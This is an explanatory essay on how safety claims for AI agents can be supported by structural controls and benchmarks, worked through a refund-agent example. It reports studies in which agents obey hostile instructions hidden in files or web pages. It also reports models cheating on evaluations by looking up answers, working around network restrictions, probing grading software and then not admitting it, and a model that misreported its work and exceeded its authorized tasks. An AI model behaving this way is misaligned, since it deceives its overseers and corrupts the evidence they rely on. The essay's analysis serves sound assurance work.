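# Structural Controls, Residual Risk and Benchmarks as Grounds for Claiming an AI Agent Is Safe

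## What it means to claim that an AI agent is safe

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can run code, send messages or move money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. A safety claim states that a specific system, in a specific setting, will not cause a specific harm beyond a stated level. The grounds for the claim are whatever its author offers to support it. Developers mostly argue either that the agent did well on tests, or that the system around it limits what it can do and its operator has stated what risk remains.

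Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent only if it works with little human oversight, pursues a broad goal by breaking it into steps, changes something in the world directly, and copes with vague instructions across a range of tasks. Many working agents are too narrow to meet the last requirement.

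A hypothetical shop uses a narrow AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds, handling 100,000 cases a year. The hazard is that it pays money the shop does not owe, for example by refunding the same parcel twice or believing a fraudster's story. Before launch, the shop ran the agent on 1,000 test cases, and it made no wrong payments. The manager now wants to tell the owners that the agent is safe.

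### The agent and its surroundings

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as S = (M, H, E), for model, harness and environment. The model takes in text and produces text, along with requests for action when it has tools. The harness is the software around the model that passes it information and carries out or refuses the requested actions. The environment is whatever those actions change, such as the order database and the shop's bank account for the refund agent.

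These parts work in a loop. The harness sends the model the customer's message and the earlier conversation. The model returns a reply, which may include a request to pay a refund. The harness checks the request against its rules and either executes it or sends back an error. If the payment succeeds, the account balance changes, and the harness reports the result to the model before the next round.

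Money leaves the account at only one point in that loop, and the model's wording doesn't reliably show what happened there. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic guide for developers, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the refund agent could write a courteous, accurate message and still pay the same refund twice.

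Researchers can measure how much the harness, the software around a model, affects safety by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five harnesses for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any attempt produced a harmful answer. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of requests alone, 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent, and 2% inside another called STELLA. GPT-6-Luna did no worse on direct requests in any harness than it did alone. But an attack that rewrites each request based on the model's earlier replies succeeded against it on 8% to 30% of requests inside the harnesses, compared with 2% for the model alone. The exact figures deserve some caution because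 a language model graded the answers and the researchers do not yet know which part of a harness causes the change. Some combinations of model and harness were safer than the model alone, so no fixed correction can convert a model's results into an agent's.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's safety can depend heavily on its harness, this time in agents doing more ordinary work, including payments and refunds. Each of its 128 cases pairs a legitimate task with a hostile instruction hidden in a file, message or web page. GLM-5.2 carried out the hidden instruction in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in Nanobot. The ranking of models changed too, with MiniMax M3 safest in OpenClaw and GLM-5.2 safest in Nanobot. The automatic grader agreed with fixed checks of attack success about 90% of the time, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the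 42-point gap. In OpenClaw, 59% of all runs completed the user's task but were also unsafe, so task completion is weak evidence that an agent acted safely.

Permissions matter at least as much. A model without access to the payment tool cannot pay a wrong refund, however badly it reasons. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) reports that Amazon's agent Kiro tried to delete and recreate a cloud environment before a 13-hour disruption, which Amazon blamed on misconfigured access controls rather than AI. That explanation is open to dispute, but the model's choice and the permission that allowed it are both part of the deployment. The users are part of it too. A refund agent that serves a few hundred regular customers receives different messages than one that is open to everybody on the internet.

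Often no single company controls all of this. The shop may rent its model from one firm and its harness from another, and set only the permissions itself. Staufer and colleagues note that, for such products, the platform cannot foresee every use and the business customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Whoever signs the safety claim is vouching for parts that other companies built and can change.

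### Harm, risk and evidence

The vocabulary for such claims comes from older branches of engineering. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A wider definition that suits software includes any state or event that can lead to harm, such as the wrong payment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a hundred wrong refunds cost the shop $1,000 at $10 each and $200,000 at $2,000 each.

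The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context. Every product has some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after its makers have taken measures to reduce it. So a safe refund agent may still pay some wrong refunds, as human clerks do. Somebody has to decide how many wrong refunds are acceptable, because measuring the agent can't determine that.

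A safety claim also needs evidence and an argument to support it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. They distinguish the claim (a true-or-false statement about the system), the evidence (records that establish facts) and the argument (the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim). For the shop, the evidence is a log of 1,000 test cases with no wrong payment, and the claim is about next year's customers. The argument has to be that the test cases resemble what those customers will send. It can fail even if the log is accurate, for instance if no test case involved a fraudster.

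### The missing parts of "this agent is safe"

ISO/IEC advise against the bare word. People tend to hear "safe" as a promise that nothing can go wrong, so the guide recommends naming the objective instead: a "protective helmet" rather than a "safety helmet". For AI systems, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list what a developer should pin down. The list includes a detailed description of the system and its deployment, the changes that would call for a new assessment, the period for which the argument holds, and a threshold for unacceptable risk. Rebuilt along those lines, the manager's sentence might read:

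> Over the next twelve months, release 4 of the refund agent will pay money the shop does not owe in at most 100 of the 100,000 cases it handles. This claim covers the agent with its present model, instructions, tools and payment permissions, answering the online store's customers in writing.

The claim includes the release number because small changes can invalidate the evidence. Based on the chemistry experiments, Lee, Sriram and Erichson recommend new tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the logic connecting them changes. The shop may not control when the model changes, since a supplier can update a rented model without notice. A newer model may not improve the agent, either. Some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* keep old models running because an upgrade can break an agent built around the previous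 model.

Naming the harm makes it clear what the claim does not cover, such as the agent sending one customer's address to another or refusing a refund the shop owes. Leaving out wrongful refusals matters because an agent that refuses every refund would satisfy the claim by never making a wrong payment. Bisconti and colleagues found something similar when they moved GPT-5.3 into a different harness. Unsafe changes fell to 3.8%, but the model also became less willing to do harmless work. They consider a low rate of unsafe outcomes hard to interpret without a measure of useful work.

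The shop chose the threshold of 100 cases in 100,000, and a stricter owner could choose 10 in 100,000. Thresholds vary widely with the stakes. For the most capable AI systems, Buhl and colleagues use the illustrative threshold of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The shop's threshold limits the number of wrong payments but not their size, so a careful owner would also limit the total loss.

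A safety claim has to be about the outcome. The statement "We tested the agent with the best available methods" describes a process, so it cannot serve as a safety claim.

### Kinds of claim

Safety claims differ in what they make safety depend on. In the review by Lee and colleagues, an absolute claim asserts that a system is acceptably safe for its purpose, without further operating limits. They treat it mostly as a heading for more specific claims. If it is meant literally, as a promise that the agent will never do harm, it faces a mathematical obstacle. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that when a language model can drive a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can always predict whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting memory and running time makes the question computable, but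 still intractable in general. They also show that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. The impossibility of a general prediction algorithm rules out a universal checking procedure, but it still allows proofs about particular systems. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent with no route to the payment service cannot use it.

Conditional claims, such as the rebuilt sentence about release 4, hold only within stated limits. They are the most common kind in the 112 studies, usually with test results as evidence. One variant claims that the agent is safe while it stays within conditions its developers have checked, and that it stops or hands over to a person when it detects that it has left them. For example, the shop could limit its claim to written messages about orders from the past year and pass everything else to a clerk. It would then have less to show about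 refunds, but it would also have to show that the agent recognises a case outside those limits.

A capability-based claim is that the agent could not do the harmful thing. The review distinguishes two reasons why this might be true. The model may lack the knowledge or reliably refuse, or the design around the model may prevent the harm. For example, the refund agent cannot pay out more than the customer spent, because the payment service rejects any larger sum. A filter that blocks the model's requests is part of the design, even if a user would experience it as a refusal. The reviewer has to examine different things in each case. An engineer can read the payment service's code and try to get a larger sum past it. A model's refusals have no such rule to read, so the reviewer has to try many ways of getting around them.

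A comparative claim is a claim that the system is no worse than something else, such as last year's version or the staff who did the job before. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, commonly promise that their cars will be at least as safe as a human driver. Such claims are attractive when nobody can say what level of safety would be acceptable. Their weakness is the baseline. Lee and colleagues found that it is frequently unclear whether anyone ever established that the older system was safe. If a shop never counted its clerks' mistakes, its owners learn very little from a claim that the system is no worse than the clerks.

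Real claims combine these kinds. For example, the shop could say that release 4 cannot pay out more than the customer spent, and that within that limit it makes no more mistakes than release 3.

### Two grounds

The first ground for a safety claim is observed behaviour. Developers give the agent a set of tasks, record what it does and infer how it will behave in use. Anthropic sketches such a test for a refund agent. The grading checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than 100, closed the ticket and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. Developers repeat each task several times because an agent can pass on one run and fail on the next. The strength of this approach is that it tests the agent's judgement, including whether it can tell a valid complaint from an invented one. How far the results support a safety claim depends on how well the tasks represent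 the situations the agent will later face.

The second ground is a set of enforced limits together with a statement of the risk that remains. A structural control is a limit that software or people outside the model enforce, whatever the model decides. In Anthropic's test, the grader detects a payment over 100 after the agent has requested it. If the shop builds the same limit into its payment service, the service blocks the payment. The limit would still allow a wrong refund of 60, so the operator has to say how many wrong refunds within the limit to expect, how much they could cost and who accepts the loss.

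Most developers use both grounds in some form, though often informally. Pan and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use in 2025. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and for 74% the teams relied mainly on human judgement for evaluation. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks, which are fixed task sets with scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and the teams mostly sought reliability, which only partly overlaps with safety. Public documents show much less of either ground. Among the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 9 document a sandbox or similar isolation, 25 disclose no internal safety results, and only 4 come with a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Companies may well do more than they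 publish, but an outsider cannot base a safety claim on unpublished work.

The two grounds usually appear together, and a simple way to find out which one the claim mainly depends on is to remove each in turn. Suppose a fraudster discovers wording that reliably gets the refund agent to request payments the shop does not owe. The 1,000 clean test cases then count for little, and the loss depends on what the payment service still refuses. Suppose instead that an engineer finds the payment service never enforced its ceiling. The claim then rests entirely on those 1,000 cases and how well they predict the next 100,000.

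## What a benchmark result can and cannot prove

The shop's manager has a log of 1,000 test cases without a wrong payment, and wants to conclude that release 4 will make at most 100 wrong payments in the next 100,000 cases. Five premises lead from the log to that conclusion:

1. The score measures the harm in question.
2. The test cases resemble the cases the agent will meet in use.
3. The agent behaves the same way in the test as it does in use.
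4. The sample is large enough for the level of safety claimed.
5. The system the shop deploys is the system it tested.

The argument needs all five. If the shop's grader checks only whether the agent closed the ticket, the agent can get a perfect score and still make any number of wrong payments. The test cases may leave out fraudsters. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and take more care than it would with real customers.

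The deployed system can easily differ from the tested one, even when the only change is an added safety measure. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what an operator can learn from old logs before changing an agent. They recorded 7,200 runs of an agent working in a command line, then considered adding a gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try again. They could not tell from the logs alone whether either of two such gates was acceptable, because no log showed what the agent does after a refusal, so they had to rerun the blocked episodes from saved states. A shop that adds a stricter payment check after testing therefore needs some new tests, although probably not a full new set.

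Only the premise about sample size can be checked with arithmetic, and it is worth checking even if we generously assume that the other four hold.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment in a fraction p of cases, and that the cases are independent, so a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. It then handles any one case correctly with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean run of n cases would happen only 5% of the time:

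(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so the tester rules out higher rates at 95% confidence. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Wrong payments per 100,000 cases |
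|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,951 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 299 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.000999% | 1 |

After 1,000 clean runs, the shop could therefore still have up to about 300 wrong payments a year, three times the limit of 100 that the manager wants to promise. Supporting that limit would take about 3,000 clean runs. Supporting a stricter limit of one wrong payment in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000, as many cases as the shop handles in three years.

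The bound is an upper limit, so the true error rate may be far lower or even zero. But the manager cannot tell from a clean test whether the agent is very good or is mediocre and got lucky. An agent that averages 100 wrong payments per 100,000 cases would complete 1,000 test cases without a mistake about 37% of the time. An agent with twice that error rate would do so about 14% of the time.

One wrong payment in the log raises the multiplier from about 3 to about 4.7, so the shop would need about 4,700 runs to support the same promise. If the shop fixes the fault, it cannot simply carry over its earlier clean runs, because the repaired agent is a new system and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

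### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and nuclear plants long before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how reliable an observer may believe a program to be after watching it run for a long time without failing. In their Bayesian approach, the observer starts with some opinion about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing should put the probability of it surviving a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). That observer should therefore give the program an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing.

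The formula works for cases as well as hours. After 1,000 clean refunds, the agent has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a wrong payment, and about a 1% chance of getting through the next 100,000. The manager's promise is more likely to hold because it allows 100 mistakes in those 100,000. On the same assumptions, the probability that the agent's error rate is within the promised level is about 63%. Few owners would call that proof, though they might accept those odds for small refunds.

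For the most dangerous systems, the amount of testing needed is impractical. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer without prior beliefs would have to see a system run for a billion hours without failure to give it even odds of doing so again. An observer with strong prior beliefs needs less testing, but then the confidence comes mostly from those beliefs. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

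A good track record is not enough either. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini show that combining the track record with failure-free tests raises confidence only modestly.

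Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 30 million years of failure-free operation to support Buhl and colleagues' illustrative threshold, a one-in-ten-million chance per year, by observation alone.

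The refund agent is in a much better position. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. The flight computer in their example handles ten inputs a second, while the shop receives a refund request about every five minutes. If each test took a minute, 100 copies of the agent could finish 300,000 tests in about two days. Writing 300,000 different, realistic cases and knowing the right answer to each would be harder.

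Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, saw the same shift when they returned to the subject. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging results mattered more. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all software, since what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

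So the 1993 results show that testing alone cannot prove extreme safety, though it can still support moderate claims like the shop's. One way around this limit is to design the system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate safety mechanisms.

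### Why the real bound is usually weaker

The 3/n rule assumes independent cases, but benchmark tasks are often closely related. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives an example from a customer service agent for a simulated phone company. The agent attempted 114 tasks four times each, and in all 456 runs it obeyed a rule against making more than one tool call per message. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate. But attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so Huang counts the 114 tasks as the independent units, which raises the bound to 2.6%.

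The effect could be much larger for the shop. Suppose its 1,000 cases were 50 situations, each worded in 20 different ways. If the wording makes no difference to whether the agent pays, the shop has only 50 independent trials, and up to 5,800 wrong payments a year remain possible. If the wording matters somewhat, the upper limit is between 300 and 5,800, but it can't be calculated from the number of runs alone.

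The bound assumes that next year's cases come from the same pool as the test cases, but fraudsters look for cases in which the agent fails. Gray Swan (2025), a security company that tests AI models, ran a month-long public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that every agent failed at least once. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, a fraudster would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In practice, fraudsters learn from their failures and can reuse or sell wording that works. The failure rate then depends on how many people know the trick, which can't be estimated from a sample of ordinary customers.

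The bound also counts all failures equally, whatever their size. Suppose one refund request in 5,000 is for a $2,000 item and the agent always gets those wrong. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain no such request about 82% of the time. Over a year the shop would receive about 20 of them and lose about $40,000. The shop can catch this problem by testing expensive orders separately, but only if it thinks to do so.

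Averages hide severe failures in a similar way. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that grades a model's answers on a five-step severity scale and converts the average to a score out of 100. A model with 95 perfect answers and 5 of the most severe failures scores 95, the same as a model with 80 perfect answers and 20 minor lapses. The tool therefore reports the rate of severe failures separately from the average.

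### What a clean run means

All these calculations assume that a run with no recorded failure had none, but the grader may have missed one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used a language model to look for cheating in recorded runs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because some cheating may have been missed.

Huang's study shows how much a benchmark result can depend on the check. It uses recordings published with τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The benchmark's own check mainly tests whether the agent reached the required outcome, and 231 of the 456 runs failed it. Huang then added other checks one at a time.

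The first addition was a program that compared each whole run with rules from the company's policy. It brought the number of flagged runs to 391. In one run, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway and passed the benchmark. The agent broke the rule against restoring such lines in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark had scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

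Another program checked whether the agent had grounds for what it did, which brought the total to 401. In most of the runs it flagged, the agent told the customer that a fault was fixed but had no final test to confirm it. In another run, the agent checked a customer's data allowance twice, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold them a top-up. The agent had followed the rule to check usage before selling data but ignored the result.

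Finally, Huang trained a monitor to predict failures from the early steps of a run, and the total reached 407. The monitor learned from the benchmark's results and largely repeated them, so its agreement with the benchmark is weak confirmation that those results are right. It detected 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark marked as failures, but none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

That leaves 49 runs in which no method found a failure. Huang does not count them as compliant, because each method can detect only its own kind of failure. The agent did not necessarily do harm in all 407 runs where a method reported a failure, because many of the rules concern procedure, such as the order of diagnostic steps, and some of the monitor's alarms may be false. The result also comes from one old model and one reading of one policy, so it is better evidence about the checks than about how often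 agents fail today.

Seven of the 20 rules applied at least once and were never broken. Huang labels these "established on suite", meaning on this set of recorded runs, and does not extend the label to deployment. The recordings do not show how often real customers would bring each kind of problem, so the counts cannot be turned into a rate for real use.

Huang shows that the probability of a policy violation is at most u + b, where u is an upper bound on the probability that a run fails the benchmark and b is an upper bound on the probability that a run breaks the policy but still passes. More benchmark runs can reduce u, but they give no information about b. Estimating b requires auditing runs that passed. For the shop, that means taking a sample of cases marked correct and checking the payments against the bank account.

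### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are much better for comparing systems. Testers can give two agents the same tasks under the same conditions, then repeat the test next month to see what has changed. Some errors also matter less in a comparison. If the grader is a little too lenient with every agent, all the scores are too high, but the differences between them may be about right. Gautam and colleagues found this for the grading model but not for the model that plays the user, because a tougher questioner can change which system looks safer. They also recommend repeating the test. For safe models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run result, while the average of nine runs was within about one point of it.

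Gray Swan (2026) launched a public comparison of this kind on December 1, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. The company pays for the tests itself and publishes the results. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates across 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This result is useful to someone choosing between those two models for work where cheating matters. So large a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and flaws in the scenarios could account for it only if they heavily favoured one model.

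The tracker is weaker evidence for any model's absolute level of safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs there, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that it has an 11% cheating rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Both figures could be right, since the two benchmarks give models different opportunities to cheat. The order of the models also changes with the hazard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first in resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, with attacks succeeding against it 2.3% of the time.

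Even an agent with the best score can fail many times. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target cheating rate should be "very close to 0%", because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If each of the shop's 100,000 cases a year offered such a chance, a rate of 0.8% would mean 800 dishonest acts.

Benchmarks also let developers notice when a new version is worse than the old one. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. A developer who looked only at usefulness would have released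 the model, since Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it wrote better and handled complex jobs better.

Outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence was. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the original news report did not identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse. But OpenAI did not need a precise failure rate to make this decision. It had an older model that did better on the same tests, and could keep offering that model while it worked on the problem.

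### Why bad results count for more

The refund agent's 1,000 test cases can give the shop good reason to reject the manager's promise, but they are too few to support it. An agent that made exactly 100 wrong payments per 100,000 cases would make about one in a test of this size, and four or more only about 2% of the time, so the shop should doubt the promise if it sees four. Even if it sees none, it cannot rule out a rate three times the promised limit.

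A bad result also depends on fewer of the five premises. If the agent pays the same refund twice in a realistic test, the shop knows it can do so, even if the sample is small and the set of tasks is incomplete. Butler and Finelli describe a similar imbalance in experiments on whether separately written programs fail independently. For extremely reliable software, they write, "negative results are possible, but never positive results". Such experiments can show that the programs do not fail independently, but they cannot run long enough to confirm independence.

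Bad results can mislead too, because the grader may have made a mistake or the task may be one that no customer would send. But an engineer can examine the transcript and payment record of a failure, whereas a clean log contains no particular case to investigate. Refusing release can also lose money if the shop's clerks make more wrong payments than the agent. The case for refusal is strongest when the failure is serious and a safer alternative is available, as it was for OpenAI.

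A developer can sometimes reasonably delay a release without waiting for the model to fail a test. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's uncertainty justified delaying the model but could not have justified releasing it.

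GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had not seen the model try to exceed its authorised scope in testing. These results did not address the danger of hacking, for which the model met OpenAI's "critical" threshold. OpenAI restricted the released version, including with systems that can stop suspicious work and a default setting that keeps the model off for business customers until an administrator enables it.

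## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

After 1,000 clean runs, the refund agent could still make up to about 300 wrong payments a year, and that limit depends on the manager's other four premises being true. Researchers discuss such premises as questions of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. A score can be valid for one conclusion but not for another. For example, the shop's log may be good evidence that the agent reads the order database correctly but poor evidence that it can resist a fraudster.

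Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept (the "construct") that its designers want to measure. A safety test in which users openly ask the refund agent to help them commit fraud has low construct validity for the shop, because the shop's losses would mostly come from requests that look legitimate.

Internal validity is the degree to which a score reflects the agent's real performance on the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) takes this to mean that high-scoring agents have the ability being tested and low-scoring agents lack it. An agent that finds the answers online can score well without having the ability, which makes its score less valid.

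External validity is how well a test result carries over to real use. It is low if the refund agent refuses simulated customers who ask once but gives in to a real customer who asks five times.

The premise that the score measures the harm in question requires construct and internal validity. The other premises require external validity: the test cases must resemble real ones, the agent must behave the same way in both, and the organization must deploy the system it tested.

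### What the scores measure

A developer choosing a model for an agent may compare the candidates on a single safety benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the choice of benchmark matters, using four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of past agent runs and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in what its tools return. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. The researchers ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on each benchmark, using the benchmark's official code and scoring. They had AgentDojo results for only five models, so their main comparison covers the 18 models with results on the other three benchmarks.

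R-Judge's main score, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of runs labelled unsafe that were unsafe, and recall (R) is the share of unsafe runs that the model caught. A program that labelled every run unsafe without reading it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, because 52.7% of R-Judge's 571 runs are unsafe. Its F1 would be 0.690. Five of 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe runs from unsafe ones to some degree.

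F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe run. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe runs, more than any other model, but its F1 score was 0.702, barely above that of a program that labels every run unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of safe and unsafe runs labelled correctly, gives that program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The benchmarks also ranked the 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of the safe runs in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence, because that benchmark scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Across all 18 models, the correlation between recognising safe runs and doing well on AgentHarm was only +0.02. Among Wang and colleagues' first seven models it was −0.64, which seemed to show a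 trade-off. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so comparisons of a few models can easily mislead.

AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on one outside test, which measures whether models comply with forbidden requests when users apply known tricks for getting around refusals. Across 19 models, the correlation was +0.72 after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge. The 95% interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is a reason to trust AgentHarm as a measure of that compliance, but not of safety in general. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with so few models.

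Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found similar disagreement when they ranked 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a benchmark that tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). InjecAgent could contribute little to agreement, because ten of the eleven models with complete results scored zero on it. But those tied scores don't explain the largest reversals. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 100% of the time on AgentDojo and 0% of the time on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test resistance to hidden instructions. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

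The problem extends beyond agents. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. All were single-turn tests, in which the model gives one answer to one prompt. Benchmarks for reasoning or knowledge mostly ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often correlated weakly or negatively. A good score on one is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another with the same label. Each benchmark may still be well made, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

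Some of the agreement Desai and colleagues did find came from the format of the tests. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the grader predicted their agreement better than whether they were supposed to measure the same concept. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

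Even one dataset can mix several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 81 AI models answered 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of requests that models should refuse. A statistical model with three underlying traits predicted answers held out from fitting clearly better than a model with one, which suggests that a single tendency to refuse does not explain the results. The three traits corresponded to direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. An AI model could therefore improve its overall score by reproducing fewer song lyrics while becoming no better at refusing to help with cybercrime.

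*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Of the 210, 79% reduced safety to pass or fail, and only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm.

The shop can avoid much of this difficulty because the harm it needs to measure is narrow and countable. It can use the order records and the refund policy to decide whether a payment was wrong, without a general theory of safety. The difficulty returns if the manager cites the underlying model's public safety score as evidence about refunds.

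A test of the right harm can still give a wrong score if the agent reaches its result in a way the tester did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on its hacking tests, and Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated. Models looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions and probed the evaluation software. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that training affects cheating more than ability does. When asked, models identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Cheating on these tests can make a model look more capable than it is, and cheating on a safety test could make an agent look safer than it is. For example, a refund agent might find the grader's list of forbidden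 payments and avoid only those.

### How closely tests resemble real use

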